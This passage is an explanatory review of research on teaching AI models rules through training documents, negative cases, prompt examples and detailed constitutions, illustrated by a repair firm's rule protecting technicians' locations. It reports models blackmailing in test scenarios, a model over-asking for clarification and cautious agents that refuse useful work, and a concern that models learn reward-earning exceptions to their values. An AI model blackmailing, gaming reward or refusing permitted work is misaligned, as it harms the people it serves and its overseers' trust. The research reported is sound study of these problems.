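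Kutasov and colleagues also lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. The benefit of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks meant to make the model less harmful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result with different documents. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. Developers therefore can't assume that a lesson from documents will last through later training.

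### The missing negative cases

Neither Anthropic study isolates the effect of negative cases. In every transcript from the scenarios resembling the tests, the assistant declined a harmful option. The researchers didn't compare this data with a version that added similar-looking scenarios where decisive action was right. An agent too cautious to do anything useful could also get a perfect score on the misconduct tests.

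A subrule can extend a rule, as when the firm adds map links, or limit it, as when the firm excludes arrival times. Li and colleagues use subrules, but their comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

A team at Google DeepMind ran into the problem while using similar methods to give Gemini 3 Flash certain traits. To teach it when to seek guidance, they generated examples in which a user's request was unclear and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the team, too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches a model to always do Y. The obvious remedy is to add negative cases, which here are requests clear enough to answer without clarification.

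The team also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this gave no consistent improvement over fine-tuning on good answers alone. These pairs contained no negative cases either, because the team wrote every request to bring out one of the traits.

The team also searched the generated data for patterns that were too common, and mixed in ordinary training conversations, which reduced other side effects. Both steps may have helped. The most effective description of the traits also explained how to balance them and when not to follow them. This suggests that writing down a rule's limits is useful, but the team didn't test that part separately.

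### Examples in a prompt

Developers can also put examples next to a definition in a model's instructions, without training the model on them. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much this helps one model convey a concept to another:

1. The first model reads a description of a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts.
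2. The second model sees the labelled texts and writes instructions that could have produced those labels.
3. The first model follows the new instructions on other texts.
4. The researchers calculate how much information the new labels give about the labels from the original description. For yes-or-no labels, the maximum is one bit per text.

Adding two texts labelled "yes" and two labelled "no" to the original definition of each of 449 criteria raised the average score by about 0.006 bits for each of two larger models and lowered it slightly for three smaller ones. With each larger model, a little over 40 criteria improved by more than random variation would normally explain. Only four did so with both models, about as many as expected by chance, so there was little sign that particular criteria reliably benefit from examples.

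A developer can learn little from these results about training on near misses. The examples changed only the model's instructions, not its weights. The researchers chose the four texts at random, so many were probably far from the boundary. Most of the criteria also concerned writing quality or style, such as humour, rather than what an assistant may do.

Examples may still be useful in a prompt despite the experiment's results. For 66% of concepts, the largest receiving models did best with a message that combined a name, a definition, an explanation and examples. For models with 7 billion parameters, an explanation worked best for 47% of concepts. A firm with a capable guard model has little reason to leave examples out of its instructions, but a few random ones are unlikely to make up for a poor definition.

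Every form of message failed to fully convey some concepts. For 65 of the 1,270 criteria in the larger study, the researchers estimated that even much stronger models of the same kind wouldn't convey the concept fully. Many of these depended on social identity or on knowledge of a community. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or strongly on about three quarters of those. A rule against mocking customers might therefore be clear to the firm's staff but difficult to convey to a model in words.

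### When readers dispute the rule

Reasons and examples help only if the people or models applying the rule interpret them the same way. He et al. had five models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

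He and colleagues borrowed 12 methods of interpretation from American law, including reading a rule narrowly, according to its text, and reading it broadly, according to its purpose. Without instructions about interpretation, all five models tended to follow the broad reading when these two methods gave opposite verdicts. This could contribute to over-refusal, although the researchers didn't test that.

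On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most or nearly most when they weren't told how to interpret the rules. Telling them all to use the same method usually made them more consistent. But if the firm's judges all read the employee-location rule the same way, whether narrowly or broadly, their agreement about the technician's street wouldn't show what the firm wants.

Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement even more. He and colleagues had one model judge each case using all 12 methods, then had another model revise the rule to make the verdicts agree more. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly.

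| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture" and other abuses | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

An entropy of 0.413 is roughly what results when one method in 12 disagrees with the rest. The torture rule shows how a rule's scope can cause such disagreements. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader could say it breaks the original rule, although nobody would say it condones torture.

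The revision has a drawback, because an answer that describes torture neutrally would probably pass the new rule but might fail the old one. Most people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but does not guarantee that they match the rulemaker's intent.

Developers can also search for disputed cases before anyone complains about them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. Twelve models answered them, and their answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

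The researchers compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the company's 2025 Model Spec. All five answers broke the Spec or had an unclear status for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Because these models' answers varied, the failures often pointed to a conflict in the Spec itself. For example, an assistant must assume that users have good intentions but also avoid enabling harm, and for some requests, every answer seems to violate one of these principles.

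The three models that checked the answers also disagreed. Pairs of them gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance given how often they flagged problems. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One checker accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because it deliberately left out established science.

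Zhang and colleagues think such disagreements show where a spec needs a clearer definition, another example or an explicit ruling on an edge case. The rates don't describe ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe a system at Cisco that uses a separate constitution for each kind of harmful content. The harassment constitution runs to more than 300 lines and includes required elements, boundary notes and worked examples. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, another model finds the ambiguous passage in the constitution and drafts a change, and a person decides whether to accept it.

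With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations in every 1,000, depending on the category and the models. With the full constitutions, the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 in every 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to explicit exclusions, which are written negative cases, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI system. The exclusions plausibly helped, but the constitutions also added decision procedures and examples, so the comparison doesn't measure the exclusions' contribution. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, still disagreed with the others far more often, which suggests that it couldn't apply such a long document reliably.

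Three leading models that read the constitutions also disagreed among themselves about the user's intent less often than three people who read them. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group was not unanimous.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The people often put a conversation in only one category when several applied, or reacted to alarming words instead of following the written procedure. This is a good reason to have models apply a long definition, but models that all agree may still have misread it in the same way, and a person has to decide what the definition should include.

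The exclusions in a labelling constitution have much the same purpose as the list of harmless content that Sharma and colleagues used to generate training data for their classifiers. The firm could therefore use one document for both labelling and generating data. For example, a ruling that arrival times are permitted could guide its labellers and also serve as the brief for generating 50 near misses.

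### Approved outputs and the meaning of a rule

Some critics doubt that any of this teaches a model what a rule means. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a record of human choices can't establish what a system ought to do. A person may prefer an answer out of moral commitment, on a whim or because they misunderstood the options, and the record is the same in each case. On this view, a model trained on approved answers learns which outputs people approved but may never learn the rule behind them.

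Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* describes a possible failure in which a model learns most of the values in its spec, but with unprincipled exceptions that let it earn more reward. If the people rating the repair firm's assistant gave high marks whenever an angry customer calmed down, the assistant might learn to protect technicians' locations except when a customer is angry.

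Some results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind fit this objection. The Gemini models could list the traits from their training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model can evidently learn the content of a document about its values without fully adopting those values.

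The best reply is the cheese experiment, in which two models trained on the same approved answers generalised in different directions, so the approvals can't have determined everything they learned. The models also applied the stated reason to subjects such as art and politics. This is much of what we would expect from someone who had understood the reason, and it counts against the objection that the documents were only more text to imitate.

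Kutasov and colleagues found that their experimental models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. They conclude that the models had taken in some of its content instead of just memorising it. The correlation is encouraging but hard to interpret, because training on more documents could have improved memory and behaviour separately.

Spizzirri's argument about human choices is also weaker for a single rule with a known author. The employee-location rule's author can state its purpose and decide difficult cases, so the firm doesn't have to infer the purpose from thousands of ratings. The model may still misunderstand the stated purpose, but near misses can help reveal the misunderstanding.

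His objection to fixed specifications is harder to answer. He argues that a system's own use can change what the words in its specification mean, so that a once-adequate definition no longer fits. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) raises a related concern, based on simulations, that assistants which don't adapt can hold people to outdated values. If the repair firm starts sending robots to customers' homes, neither the original rule nor its training examples will settle whether a robot's coordinates count as an employee's. The rule's stated reason, keeping staff safe, suggests that they don't unless a technician is travelling with the robot.

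Spizzirri objects to specifications that people stop revising, not to written specifications in general. He accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. A guard model for one rule fits that description better than an assistant that acts on its own for days. Even for the guard model, someone at the firm would have to notice the first question about a robot, decide what the rule should cover, and add the ruling and new near misses to the training data.
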